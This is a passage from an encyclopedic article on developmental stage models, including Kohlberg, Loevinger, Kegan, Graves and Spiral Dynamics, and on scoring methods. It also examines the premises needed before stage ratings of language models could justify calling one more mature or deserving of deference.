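# Spiral Dynamics and other developmental stage models as measures of human and AI maturity

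## What a stage model claims, and what judging maturity by one assumes

Stage models of development are psychological theories in which people grow through a fixed series of steps. Each step is a different way of understanding the world, not just more knowledge. Jean Piaget's account of how children learn to reason is the classic example. Spiral Dynamics is one of the best known outside universities. It is a sequence of colour-coded value systems that Don Beck and Christopher Cowan developed from the work of the psychologist Clare Graves. People use these models to judge how mature a person, a group or, lately, an AI system is.

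*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) tested 29 language models by having each complete twenty unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...". One of the 29, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated all the answers on a five-stage scale of adult development. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at Stage 5, the top of the scale, GPT-5.5 between Stages 4 and 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo at Stage 2.

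Xiao and colleagues say that the labels describe how a piece of text is organised and that language models do not have human developmental stages. They do not treat the labels as a ranking by maturity, and human raters in the study were told to ignore morality, intelligence and "general maturity". Concluding that one model is more mature than another therefore requires additional premises, which depend on what a stage is.

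### What makes a series of steps a stage model

Reams (2014), in *A Brief Overview of Developmental Theory*, gives four requirements, all of which go back to Piaget.

Stages have to differ in kind. Lawrence Kohlberg, the Harvard psychologist who extended Piaget's approach to morality, gives a good illustration in his 1971 lecture *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*. His four-year-old son had given up meat because it is bad to kill animals. One night Kohlberg read him a story about a seal hunt, and the boy got angry and said there was one kind of meat he would eat, the hunters. The boy differed from adults in how he reasoned about killing and what people deserve, not in lacking a fact they have. Piaget called this sort of difference a difference of stage.

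The stages also have to come in one order, with no skipping. People may move at different speeds, stop at any stage, or be partly in two stages at once, but on Kohlberg's account nobody reaches Stage 5 without first going through Stage 4.

Each stage must also be a coherent whole, with one way of organising thought underlying a person's answers on many topics, so the theorist has to separate structure from content. Kohlberg asked boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for the funeral. In an Atayal village, where funerals were smaller, boys said he should steal because he needed her to cook. Kohlberg scored both answers at the same stage because they differ in content but share a structure, in which the wife's life matters for what she is worth to her husband.

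Last, a later stage has to take in the earlier one and reorganise it. This is also the usual explanation of why nobody can skip a stage. Bachkirova (2018), in *Psychological development in adulthood and coaching*, reports the common analogy that nothing gets from atoms to cells without going through molecules, because cells are made of molecules. This requirement, much more than the fixed order, makes "later" sound like "higher". Hair also changes in a nearly fixed order, from dark to grey, but people don't regard grey hair as more advanced.

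### Hard, soft and functional stages

Some models called stage models do not meet all four requirements. In a 1984 reply to critics of Kohlberg's theory, Kohlberg, Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer divided stage models into functional, soft and hard types, a classification that Reams summarises.

Functional stages meet the fewest requirements. Erik Erikson's life-span stages are the standard example. Each is a crisis typical of an age, such as working out who one is as a teenager. Kohlberg and his co-authors put Harry Stack Sullivan's levels of interpersonal maturity in the same class. The steps follow the typical course of a life in Western culture, and the later ones do not strictly contain the earlier ones.

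Soft stages describe a whole self, and the main example is Jane Loevinger's theory of ego development. Loevinger claimed a fixed order, structured wholes and integration of earlier stages into later ones. But she defined her stages partly by motives and by how people defend their picture of themselves, so an investigator has to infer structure from answers that mix it with content. Kohlberg and his student Cheryl Armon drew the line between hard and soft stages a little differently. According to *Illuminating Major Creative Innovators with the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, they held that hard stages unfold in a universal sequence, while development through soft stages depends on experiences that vary with personality, upbringing, social class and age.

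Hard stages cover one domain, such as logic or moral judgement, and are defined only by operations of thought that show up in what people say. The theorist also names an end point, drawn from a conception of human rationality, and treats each stage as closer to it than the last. Piaget and Kohlberg accepted this commitment, but Loevinger did not, and she made no claim that later stages are better.

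"Hard" is not a grade of evidence, although it sounds like one. A hard stage model commits its author to more, which leaves more ways for it to be wrong. (It was also Kohlberg and his colleagues who drew up the categories, and Kohlberg's own theory came out as hard.)

### What each model puts in stages

**Piaget** studied logic, or how children reason about quantity, space, cause and rules. His theory is usually summarized in four stages, which are sensorimotor (up to about age two), preoperational (two to seven), concrete operational (seven to eleven) and formal operational (from about twelve). He also talked to Swiss children about the rules of marbles. Children at first aren't aware of the rules as rules, then treat them as sacred, and later see them as something the players have agreed on. Piaget was more interested in the processes that drive a child's development than in the stages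 themselves. Reams mentions that Piaget called the fascination with stages, and with how to speed children through them, the "American problem".

**Kohlberg** studied moral reasoning. In his best-known dilemma, people judge whether Heinz should steal a drug that he cannot afford and that might save his dying wife. A person's stage depends on the reasons they give, not on their verdict. Kohlberg found six stages. Crain (1985) points out in *Theories of Development* that only the first three have much in common with Piaget's. The table follows Kohlberg's own descriptions.

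| Level | Stage | Reason for obeying a rule | What gives a human life its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1. Punishment and obedience | Avoiding punishment | The person's status or possessions |
| Pre-conventional | 2. Instrumental relativist | Rewards and returned favours | Its use to that person or to others |
| Conventional | 3. Interpersonal concordance, or "good boy–nice girl" | Avoiding disapproval | The affection of family and others |
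| Conventional | 4. Law and order | Avoiding censure by legitimate authority, and guilt | Its place in a moral or religious order |
| Post-conventional | 5. Social contract | Keeping the respect of an impartial spectator | Community welfare and universal rights |
| Post-conventional | 6. Universal ethical principle | Avoiding self-condemnation | Respect owed to every individual |

Post-conventional reasoning therefore means Stages 5 and 6. Even on Kohlberg's account, only about half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage, whatever the moral dilemma.

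**Loevinger** studied the ego, by which she meant the process of making coherent sense of oneself and other people. She came to the subject from research on women's attitudes to family life, after the usual methods of analysis had not worked on the results. Her stages run from impulsive and self-protective, through conformist and conscientious, to autonomous and integrated. She judged a person's stage by how they finished sentences like "Rules are..." or "When I am criticized...".

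**Susanne Cook-Greuter** extended the top of Loevinger's scale by replacing its last stage with two new ones, construct-aware and unitive. She did so after noticing sentence completions that fitted neither the scoring manual nor the theory, and collecting 1,800 late-stage responses over many years. At this end of the scale, people become more aware that they construct their knowledge, including the categories they use to describe themselves. When scoring, she looks for what a person can take a perspective on.

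**Robert Kegan** built his theory around a similar idea. People are "subject to" some things, meaning that they see the world through them and cannot step back from them, and can examine other things as objects. As people develop, they become able to examine things they were once subject to. Stages 1 and 2, which are uncommon in adults, revolve around impulses and then around concrete needs and deals. At Stage 3, the socialized mind, people take their identity from relationships and other people's expectations. At Stage 4, the self-authoring mind, they can examine those expectations and reject some based on their own values. At Stage 5, the self-transforming mind, they can also examine and reject parts of their own value system, and can consider several systems at once. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 on this scale.

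**Michael Commons**, of Harvard Medical School, turned from the person to the task. His measure, hierarchical complexity, counts how many layers of coordination a task requires. Commons, in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* (2007), uses the sum 3 × (4 + 1) as an example. Someone who can add and can multiply still has to coordinate the two, in an order that isn't arbitrary, so the whole sum sits one order above adding or multiplying alone. Mere quantity does not raise the order. Finding out how two coins landed takes two questions where one coin takes one, but the second question is no more complex than the first. If $h(A)$ is the order of a task $A$, then the stage of a participant $S$ on a set of tasks $\mathcal{A}$ is the highest order that $S$ completes successfully at least once:

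$$\text{stage}(S,\mathcal{A}) = \max\{\,h(A) : A \in \mathcal{A},\ S \text{ completes } A\,\}$$

The orders run from 0 to 14. Commons regards all of them as hard stages because people either complete a task or don't. He expects that a person will normally be at different stages in different task areas. He says the highest stage reflects success on the most complex tasks "rather than intellectual maturity".

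Stage models measure different quantities, which is easy to miss because they share vocabulary. In Kohlberg's theory, Stage 4 means respect for authority and the maintenance of social order for its own sake. In Kegan's, it means an inner system of values that a person can put above outside authority, which is close to the opposite. In Commons's model, order 4 is the use of single words as names and commands, as toddlers do. A person might well be far along one of these scales and in the middle of another, so a reported stage has no definite meaning unless the report names the scale.

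### The five claims behind a judgement of maturity

In *Stage Models of Adult Development*, Bjorgaard complains that people often leave the foundations of these models unexamined and misapply them as a result. Suppose someone concludes from a set of stage ratings that the highest-rated AI system is the most mature, and that people should therefore defer to it more or give its interests more weight. The foundations of that judgment are a chain of five claims, all of which are needed to reach the conclusion. They are as follows.

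1. **Answers can be scored reliably.** Competent raters who see the same answers place them at the same stage, or near it, and a second round of testing gives much the same result. People who use no test need this claim as well. Alis, in *The Vertical Development of AI*, reads the essays of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as the work of a "later stage" writer, because he looks for opposing views and keeps admitting uncertainty; Sam Altman of OpenAI strikes her as pragmatic and goal-oriented. That is scoring too, without a manual.

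2. **The scores reflect stages reached in a fixed order.** Raters could agree perfectly and still be picking up something else, such as education or skill with words, both of which Xiao and colleagues expect to vary along with the answers to their test. For the score to be a stage, people have to pass through the levels in sequence.

3. **A later stage is better in the respect that matters.** The relevant respect might be honesty, or kindness, or good judgement under pressure, and it depends on what the judgement is for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* separates two things that could improve from stage to stage: the moral quality of someone's thinking, and the sophistication of the psychological machinery behind it. Kohlberg asserted the first, and held that his steps lead to "an increased morality of value judgment". Loevinger and Commons asserted nothing of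 the kind about their own scales.

4. **The scale means the same thing for an AI.** When a person writes a Stage 5 answer, the theorist treats it as a sign of how that person takes in experience. The same words from a language model would have to be a sign of the same thing, or at least of something that matters in the same way. It is possible to use the scale on AI without this claim. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the moral explanations of language models with the human distribution over Kohlberg's stages, in which Stage 4 dominates, and treats the theory only as "methodological scaffolding". When the subject is a human being, the fourth claim is trivially true.

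5. **Being better in that respect entitles the agent to more authority or moral weight.** This belongs to ethics and politics, and no test can settle it. People defer to surgeons about surgery without giving them a second vote in elections, so anyone who makes the claim has to say which kind of case this is.

If any one of the five claims fails, the stage score no longer supports the conclusion, even if the other four hold. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five together a chance of only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conclusion might still be true if a claim fails, but the case for trusting the person or system would then have to rest on other grounds, such as a long record of good decisions.

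## How Graves derived his levels and how Spiral Dynamics changed them

The levels of Spiral Dynamics began as categories of student essays about maturity. Clare Graves taught psychology at Union College in Schenectady, New York. In the early 1950s, at the end of a survey course, a student asked him which of the theories was right. Graves was tired of judging between theories, so he decided to collect people's views on a topic they were bound to disagree about and look for a pattern in the disagreement. In *A Systems Conception of Personality* (1971), the record of a seminar, he recalled that the topic was what a psychologically healthy adult is like. He used "mature adult" to mean much the same thing.

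### Sorting the essays

Between 1952 and 1959, Graves studied about 1,065 men and women aged 18 to 61 without telling them. They were students in his course on the normal personality, which he taught at a men's college, a women's college and an adult extension division.

1. For about four weeks the students discussed what a description of a mature person ought to cover. Each then wrote an essay giving their own view. Graves wanted people who knew little psychology, so he told them not to read any in the meantime.
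2. For the next four weeks they met in small groups, presented their essays and took criticism from each other. Each student then wrote a defence of the original view or a revised one. Graves watched through one-way mirrors when he could.
3. For the last four weeks they studied what established psychologists had written about the mature personality, and again wrote a defence or a revision. Graves interviewed students afterwards about what had changed their minds.
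4. Each year, seven to nine new judges who knew nothing about the project sorted the essays into the fewest categories they could, without forcing any to fit. They worked alone first and then together. If they could not all agree on an essay, it went into an unclassifiable pile.

Graves's accounts differ on some details. In 1971 he said each phase lasted five weeks and described eight rounds of essays. In a 1978 talk, printed as *Clare W. Graves Lecture* (2022), he described 18 groups over nine years. Both times he said the judges could classify about 60% of the essays, so the theory is based only on those.

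The first judges found two broad categories, each with two versions. Some students thought that a mature person denies or sacrifices the self now, either for a reward later or for acceptance now. Others thought that a mature person expresses the self, either in a calculating way at other people's expense or in a way that is not at their expense. Every later panel found the same four versions. The judges were new each year, but each panel sorted all the essays collected so far, including those that earlier panels had sorted, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds.

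A few essays survive in *Conceptions of the Mature Personality from Dr. Graves' Research*. One student wrote that, for a mature person, career goals "of material, political or social nature are seen as insignificant", and that such a person can give affection without needing any in return. The collection labels this essay an early form of self-denial for acceptance. In another essay, by someone moving out of calculating self-expression, the mature person turns life's conflicts into experiences "which are to her advantage".

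The first of these students also suspected an "evaluative force which seeks by means of this document to classify my personality". Graves believed that his subjects had no idea what he was doing, but this one came close to working it out. The student asked whether to "describe myself or what I would like to be", and chose the ideal. The question matters because Graves came to treat the essays as miniature versions of their writers' whole personalities, and the person someone would like to be may be quite different from who they are.

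### From categories to an order

Sorting produces types, but no order among them. Graves got the order mainly from the revised essays. Some students never changed their view. Some changed it only at the edges, for example by swapping a Jewish version of self-sacrifice for a Catholic one. Graves called this peripheral change. Others changed centrally, and he reported that those who did always took the same next step:

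- from self-denial for a later reward to calculating self-expression;
- from calculating self-expression to self-denial for acceptance;
- from self-denial for acceptance to self-expression that does not cost others anything.

Graves also observed how freely people behaved in unfamiliar situations. He hypothesized that adults move from less freedom to more, and on that assumption the observations gave him the same sequence.

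Part of the back-and-forth pattern follows from a definition. In 1978 Graves described central change as a switch from expressing the self to sacrificing it, or the reverse, so every central change has to alternate between the two. That description doesn't determine which of the two kinds of self-denial a student would adopt after giving up calculated self-expression, so it is a real finding if all such students adopted the same one.

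Students in each category also changed their minds for different reasons. Those who believed in sacrifice for a later reward usually defended their view against their peers but might give way to the right authority. Graves remembered an Orthodox Jewish student who was unmoved by Protestant and Catholic authorities but accepted the same point from a Jewish one. Students who wanted acceptance gave way to their peers. The calculating students trusted only information they had found themselves, and the fourth group accepted a good point from anyone.

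In 1959 Graves found that some of his subjects had reached the fourth group's ideal of maturity and were now giving it up, which he called the shock of his life. That ideal was close to the self-actualising person described by Abraham Maslow, the psychologist known for the hierarchy of needs, who thought of it as an end state that some people could reach. These subjects now thought that a mature person adjusts to the realities of existence, a view that nobody had put forward before. Graves concluded that maturity has no final form. In 1978 he told an audience that there is "no such thing as a mature human being", only ways of acting out what one currently takes maturity to be.

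Another category appeared when the colleges began to admit people they had previously excluded. One of them began an essay by calling the world a jungle. Graves labelled this view "express self impulsively at any cost" and found scattered examples of it in earlier years' essays. He placed it before the category of self-denial for a later reward because it changed into that view.

That brought the total to six. Graves said in 1971 that none of his subjects had produced data for the two lowest levels and that he had constructed them from anthropological literature. This is hard to reconcile with his 1978 list of the categories of student essays, which included sacrifice to the ways of one's elders, the second level.

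Graves's list of levels changed considerably across his other papers. His 1965 paper *Man* has no separate level for impulsive self-expression, so its numbering does not match the later numbering. His table *Hypothesized Levels of Human Existence*, from the early 1960s, has at least nine levels, with motives adapted from another psychologist's version of Maslow's hierarchy, so the essays were evidently not his only source.

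### Watching the groups

Most of the students later took another of Graves's courses, in abnormal, experimental or organisational psychology. He gave them personality tests in those courses and grouped them by essay category without telling them. Students who had not written essays were in separate groups, as a rough control. He then gave the groups problems with many possible answers and recorded how they organised themselves, how long they took and how many solutions they found.

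The groups who believed in self-expression without cost to others found more solutions than all the other groups combined, and their solutions were better and took less time. Graves found no difference in intelligence that would explain this; the highest correlation he knew of between level and intelligence was 0.15. He concluded that "a personality reorganization which is almost unbelievable" takes place at this level, and much of what people later said about a leap to a higher tier comes from these sessions. But Graves did all the observing himself, and he knew which group was which because he had assembled them.

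He followed people outside class too, and went to parties to watch how they behaved. The results were so contradictory that he needed from 1961 to 1976 to make sense of them. (He later threw out the raw data.)

### Life problems and the systems that cope with them

Graves eventually explained the sequence by two series that develop together: the problems people face in life, which he lettered A, B, C and so on, and the brain systems for coping with them, which he lettered N, O, P and so on. Each level of existence pairs one of each, so DQ means problems of type D handled by system Q. He drew the two series as a double helix.

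Graves's article *Human Nature Prepares for a Momentous Leap* (1974), parts of which the magazine's editor wrote, describes how solving the problems of each level creates those of the next. Tribal custom keeps people safe until some of them notice that they are individuals and start to struggle for themselves. A few win power, the rest submit, and both groups want to know why life is like this. They find an answer in a divine plan with rules for everyone. Once the rules have made life secure, some people ask why they can't have some pleasure now. They get it through science and ambition, but those who got rich by using others find that nobody likes them, and they turn to community and inner peace. Meanwhile, the outside world has been deteriorating, and the seventh level has to deal with that problem.

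The colours in the table come from Beck and Cowan (1996). The last column gives the origin of each level as Graves described it in 1971.

| Letters | Colour | What happens to the self | Plain description | Where Graves got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AN | Beige | Expressed, by reflex | Living from one bodily need to the next, with hardly any sense of being a separate person | Anthropological reading |
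| BO | Purple | Sacrificed to the ways of the elders | Tribe, spirits, ritual and customs that nobody questions | Anthropological reading |
| CP | Red | Expressed, and to hell with others | Power, reputation and pleasure now; shame but no guilt | Essays of a new kind, found after the first sorting |
| DQ | Blue | Sacrificed now for reward later | One right way, laid down by a higher authority; guilt and duty | First sorting of essays |
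| ER | Orange | Expressed, but calculatingly | Many ways of doing things and one best way; success, science, material comfort | First sorting of essays |
| FS | Green | Sacrificed now for acceptance now | Many right ways; feelings, equality and the approval of one's peers | First sorting of essays |
| GT, later A′N′ | Yellow | Expressed, but never at others' expense | Seeing the world as one connected system; little fear or compulsion | First sorting of essays |
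| HU, later B′O′ | Turquoise | Sacrificed to the realities of existence | Accepting how much nobody will ever know, and living with it | A few people who left GT, from 1959 |

The entries in the third column alternate. Graves's *1982 Seminar Handout* describes people at the odd-numbered levels as trying to gain power over the external world, and people at the even-numbered levels as trying to make peace with an inner one. Levels two steps apart therefore resemble each other. Graves liked to annoy his FS students by telling them they were about as authoritarian as their DQ parents. At a meeting of humanistic psychologists where everybody else had taken off their shoes and was sitting on the floor, he fetched a chair and kept his shoes on, and the others tried hard to make him do as they did.

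Graves meant the brain systems literally. In 1978 he told his audience that they could see the difference between N tissue and O tissue under a microscope. But he had admitted at the 1971 seminar that he inferred what the brain must be like from how people behave. One participant called this a pseudo-explanation, with good reason. If the reason for believing in a Q system is that some people behave in DQ ways, the Q system can't also explain why they do. Graves replied that researchers could already change behaviour with chemicals. That is evidence that brain chemistry affects behaviour, but not that the brain has these particular systems in this order.

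### How people change, and where the series ends

Graves listed six conditions for moving up a level. Suppose a salesman at ER has made his money and is lonely. To move to FS, he must have the potential to change, which Graves thought some people lack because of their brains or their circumstances. He must also have solved his present problems, or he will have no energy left for new ones. Then something has to disturb him (Graves called this dissonance), and he has to understand why another promotion won't help. Barriers such as his family's dependence on his commission must no longer hold him back. Finally, he needs surroundings in which he can consolidate the new way of living.

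Graves thought that disturbance alone does not move people to a new level. He observed that people who were disturbed first went backwards and tried their old solutions again. They could also come close to a new level and then drop back. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, for example, many Americans began to conserve fuel in what he thought was a seventh-level way, then decided they had been tricked and returned to their old habits. He saw no evidence that anyone can push another person up a level, and thought people can only provide conditions in which it might happen. He was glad of this, because otherwise people could manipulate each other into anything.

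Graves meant the same sequence to describe individuals, cultures and the whole species. He dated the second level to about 40,000 years ago, the third to 10,000, the fourth to about 4,000 and the seventh to the years after the Second World War. He dated the fifth to 600 years ago in one talk and 1,400 in another. These dates came from his reading of history, and his classroom study could not have established them. The idea that his students were repeating that history also came from his reading.

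Late in his career Graves began to suspect that there are only six basic themes, which repeat on a much larger scale. GT, the seventh level, reminded him of AN, the first, except that the concern is the survival of all life instead of one's own. HU reminded him of BO because both involve bowing to something larger. He therefore renamed GT and HU as A′N′ and B′O′, and people now call the idea the "six on six" hypothesis. Graves regarded the idea as unproven, but he listed among his findings that every seventh system brings more change than the six before it combined, although only one seventh system had ever appeared.

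The series has no last level. Graves expected further systems to emerge as long as solutions created new problems and the brain had capacity left.

### A mismatch between a person and their surroundings

Because a level is a pair, its two halves can fail to match. Graves saw an example in his daughter and her fiancé, who taught at the same high school. He thought they had moved past ER and were entering FS, where people trust others and assume that things will work out. The school still operated at ER and had a rule against employing married couples.

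Graves's daughter and her fiancé told the school where they worked that they were getting married, and it fired them immediately. They still bought a house with no money, because they could not conceive of the money not coming. People at ER, Graves said, would have kept quiet about the wedding and come back the next year, after everyone had signed the contracts. In his letter notation, the couple were using system S on problems of type E. They were higher on his scale than people at ER, who would have kept their jobs, but they handled the situation worse.

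The opposite mismatch can also occur. Someone who relies on Q, the system for finding and following the one right rule, will probably find a competitive sales office confusing, because it poses E problems and people there treat rules as something to get around.

### What Graves thought a level was

Graves's levels were theoretical constructs, and real people vary around them. He compared a pure level to absolute zero, which nothing reaches but from which one can measure. When a higher system takes over, the earlier ones weaken but remain. At any moment, he said, at least three systems matter in a person's behaviour: the dominant one, the one coming up and the one going down. Apart from pathological cases, he knew of nobody who did less than half of their thinking in a single system, but the rest could be in other systems. The same person might be moving forward on one problem and backward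 on another.

For that reason he thought one should ask at what level a person thinks about a particular issue, such as rules, parents or God, rather than what level the person is at. He expected only people with closed personalities, who keep their beliefs when their circumstances change, to answer at the same level about everything.

Graves also denied that later levels are better in themselves. In a passage quoted in connection with his book *The Never Ending Quest* (2005), he argues that no form of existence is superior in all circumstances, but one that suits the conditions someone lives in is "the better form of living for those realities". Christopher Cowan and Natasha Todorovic compiled the book after his death from an unfinished manuscript, papers and tapes, and in it they call the levels "artifacts of the theory, not the theory, itself".

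At the 1971 seminar, Graves described a 27-year-old prisoner, settled at the DQ level, who had been locked up for 18 years and had no one outside. The man had found a father figure in the superintendent and was happy for the first time. Graves thought the man could be opened up to the next level but refused to do it. When someone asked him in 1978 about practical uses of the theory, he ruled out raising the level of a person, a group or a society. He recommended matching people with teachers and managers who suited the way they already thought.

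He was not entirely consistent, though. He said of the GT problem-solvers that "these people were better", called the ancient Greeks very good "low level people", and told the same 1971 seminar that humanity's serious problem was to get as many people as possible above ER. Some of this fits his principle. If overpopulation and dwindling resources are the problems of the age, the system that copes with them is the better one for that age. But this depends on his view of the age's problems, and it would not make a GT person a better prisoner, teacher or neighbour. Reitter (2018), in *Clare W. Graves and the Turn of Our Times*, reads him as denying that people at higher levels are morally superior while granting them a more evolved sense of maturity.

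### What Beck and Cowan added

Few psychologists ever examined Graves's theory. According to his editors, Graves had seen colleagues attack Maslow at a conference, and he held back his own work until he thought it could withstand similar attacks. He published one article on the theory in an academic psychology journal, in 1970. Then his health failed, and he died in 1986 with his book unfinished. As Reitter complains, Graves's followers elaborated the theory without really questioning it.

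The most important of them were Don Beck, a professor at what is now the University of North Texas, and Cowan, who taught communications. Beck met Graves in 1975, and Cowan joined them soon afterwards. The two founded a consulting company in 1979 and used the theory with organisations in North America and, in Beck's case, in South Africa. Their book *Spiral Dynamics* came out in 1996. It kept Graves's eight levels and their order, and made these changes:

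- Each level got a colour, which Graves had never used. The express-self levels have warm colours and the sacrifice-self levels cool ones.
- Each level became a "value meme", written vMEME. A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's sense, is a piece of culture that spreads from person to person by copying. Beck and Cowan thought of a value meme as something that attracts smaller memes and binds them into a worldview. Blue, for instance, would hold together ideas about duty, sin and delayed reward.
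- The levels from Beige to Green became the first tier, and those from Yellow onward the second. Graves had already separated six "subsistence" levels from the "being" levels above them, so this was largely a new name for his own division.
- They added a ninth level, Coral, without being able to say what it was like.

Colours are easier to remember than letter pairs, but they lose information. "FS" stands for a kind of problem and a way of coping with it, whereas "Green" stands for one thing, and in practice it tends to become a description of a person. Describing the mismatch at the high school in colours requires a second colour for the school. Beck and Cowan kept the idea that values respond to life conditions, but it is no longer part of the label.

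Spiral Dynamics also put more emphasis on values. Graves had told his 1978 audience that it was "somewhat misleading" to know him for his work on values, because they were only one product of the psychological systems he was studying. Cowan and Todorovic later maintained that Spiral Dynamics differs from Graves's theory mainly in terminology. But they wrote in the foreword to Graves's book that compiling it had made Cowan critical of parts of his own book, and that he now saw how easy it was to oversimplify. They also warned that newcomers often turn the levels into a simple typology.

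### What Wilber changed

Ken Wilber is an American writer whose integral theory is meant to combine psychology, spirituality and social science in a single framework. He mentioned Graves in 1986, drew on him in a 1995 book, and built Spiral Dynamics into his *Integral Psychology* in 1999. Beck was interested in working with Wilber, but Cowan thought Wilber's theory was overtly spiritual and had little to do with Graves. Cowan and Todorovic later also rejected Wilber's use of the "Mean Green Meme". Beck and Cowan were already at odds because Cowan had registered "Spiral Dynamics" as a service mark, and by 1999 they had stopped working together.

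Beck launched Spiral Dynamics Integral, or SDi, at the start of 2002. It combined the eight levels with Wilber's four quadrants, which separate the inner and outer sides of individuals and groups. This partnership was also brief, as Beck and Wilber had fallen out by 2005 over the changes Wilber was making.

Wilber's *Integral Spirituality* (2006) sets out those changes. Wilber thinks people develop along many separate lines, such as thinking, feeling, relationships and morality, and in this book he limits Spiral Dynamics to the values line. To compare progress on different lines, he introduces "altitudes", a general scale that he describes as free of content. On this scale a stage of moral reasoning and a stage of ego development can share a colour, although the tests for them measure different things. The comparison therefore depends on a separate argument for matching the stages, because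 giving them the same colour does not show that they are equally advanced.

Wilber also recoloured the levels in the order of the rainbow, to match the energies of the tantric tradition. Beige became Infrared, Purple became Magenta, Blue became Amber and Yellow became Teal, while Red, Orange, Green and Turquoise kept their names. Beck and Cowan had expected the second tier to have six levels, following Graves's six themes. Wilber cut it to two and added a third tier of four spiritual levels, from Indigo to Clear Light, which he took from the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo. Beck and Cowan no longer agreed on much, but neither accepted the third tier as part of Graves's theory.

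By 2010 three versions were in circulation: Cowan and Todorovic's trademarked Spiral Dynamics, Beck's SDi, and Wilber's altitudes. Someone who calls a colleague Green may mean that the colleague values community and consensus or, in Wilber's later sense, has reached a certain level of logical reasoning.

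## Assigning a stage to a person

People who call a colleague Green, a stage in Spiral Dynamics, usually do so without a test. Most stage models have one, but the tasks are quite different. Loevinger's subjects complete sentences, Kohlberg's discuss a moral dilemma with an interviewer, and people who take the Defining Issues Test rank arguments written by someone else. A reliable test requires both that scorers agree and that the same person answers similarly when tested again a month later.

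### Finishing sentences

Loevinger's Washington University Sentence Completion Test gives people 36 beginnings of sentences, or stems, to complete with the first thing that comes to mind. A trained scorer then works out a stage from the answers. Xiao and colleagues print all 36 stems, including "Education...", "What gets me into trouble is...", "A man's job..." and "My mother and I...". They left the questions about sex, family and gender roles out of their own test because they thought them too invasive.

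1. The scorer takes one stem at a time and rates everybody's answers to it before going on to the next. That way, a striking answer to one stem does not affect how the scorer reads the same person's answer to another.
2. For each answer, the scorer finds the closest match in a manual, which lists typical completions of that stem at each stage. Someone who writes that rules are "necessary" will match an earlier category than someone who writes that rules are useful until they defeat their own purpose.
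3. The scorer counts how many of the 36 ratings fall at each stage and applies a set of cut-offs to the counts.

The last step gives extra weight to the rarer answers at either end of the scale instead of averaging them all. Loevinger chose this because nearly everyone writes many commonplace answers. Under the standard cut-offs, about five answers at the impulsive stage are enough to place a person there, and about five at the autonomous stage or beyond are enough for autonomous. This is reasonable if people seldom write an autonomous answer by luck, but a high score can depend on five short answers, and one generous rating can change it.

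In their original 1970 manual, Loevinger and Ruth Wessler reported a typical correlation of about 0.86 between two trained scorers' overall ratings. The scorers chose the same stage about 60% of the time and were nearly always within half a stage of each other.

### Interviewing

According to Reams, Piaget adapted the psychoanalytic interview into a conversation with set topics but no fixed script. Kohlberg's interviews are similar. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug and why, and whether it would matter if he didn't love his wife or if the dying person were a stranger.

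The scorer works from a transcript, using a long manual that Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues developed. The scorer separates the person's reasons for saving the life from their reasons for keeping the law, then looks for a match for each reason in the manual. A weighted average of the stages, multiplied by 100, gives a "moral maturity score", so 350 is halfway between Stage 3 and Stage 4. Nobody can score 600 because Kohlberg stopped scoring Stage 6. Crain explains that hardly anyone used Stage 6 consistently and that Kohlberg's dilemmas did not distinguish it well from Stage 5.

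Colby and her colleagues reported correlations between scorers of up to 0.98, which is very high for an interview. One reason may be that Kohlberg's samples ranged from ten-year-olds to men in their thirties. Scorers who can easily tell a child's reasoning from an adult's will get a high correlation, even if they often disagree about which of two adults is at a higher stage.

Kegan's Subject–Object Interview takes 60 to 90 minutes. The person talks about times they felt angry, torn, successful and so on, and a certified coder looks for what they can reflect on and what they cannot step back from. Xiao and colleagues still call it the gold standard for Kegan's stages. The interview's cost is the main reason people look for something shorter.

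### Ranking other people's arguments

James Rest designed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) to measure moral development in Kohlberg's sense without an interview. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the format before applying it to language models. The full test has six dilemmas. After each one, the person says what the character should do, or chooses "can't decide". They then rate the importance of twelve considerations and rank the top four. Rest assigned most of the considerations to stages in advance, so nobody has to interpret what the person says.

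Some of the twelve considerations belong to no stage. A few express a general hostility to the existing order, and researchers ignore them. Others are nonsense that Rest included as a check, because anyone who ranks several of them highly is probably reading carelessly or choosing whatever sounds impressive.

The main result is the P-score, for "post-conventional". An item at Stage 5 or 6 earns four points if the person ranks it first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. For $D$ dilemmas,

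$$P = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(5-i)\,S_{d,i}}{10D}$$

where $S_{d,i}$ is 1 if the item ranked $i$ in dilemma $d$ is post-conventional and 0 if it is not. In Tanmay and colleagues' example, someone ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 in that order, and only 12 and 3 are post-conventional. That earns 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 available points, or 60 for the one dilemma. With six dilemmas there are 60 points in all, and a person who collects 27 of them has a P-score of 27/60 × 100 = 45.

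A P-score of 45 means that the person gave 45% of their points to post-conventional considerations, not that they are at Stage 4 or Stage 5. Two people with this score may have given the other 55% to different things, one to personal loyalties and the other to the law, so the DIT scores those separately. If three of the twelve considerations in every dilemma were post-conventional, someone who ranked them at random would score 25 on average, not zero.

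Disagreement between scorers is not a problem with the DIT, because anyone who applies the formula to the same answers gets the same number. Rest and his colleagues put the test's retest reliability in the high 0.70s or low 0.80s, so most of the remaining error comes from the people taking it. The DIT is also less demanding than Kohlberg's interview, because a person may recognise a principled argument as the best of twelve without being able to think of it.

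Different versions of the test aren't interchangeable. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research* (Han, 2023) uses a short behavioural version with 24 questions. Each question offers three reasons for a decision, one of which is post-conventional. The P-score is the percentage of questions on which the person picks that reason, so a random guesser would average 33. The mean among 1,596 undergraduates was 52.61. A student who scores 45 is below average on this version, but we can't infer from this what a 45 means on Rest's version.

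### Scoring complexity

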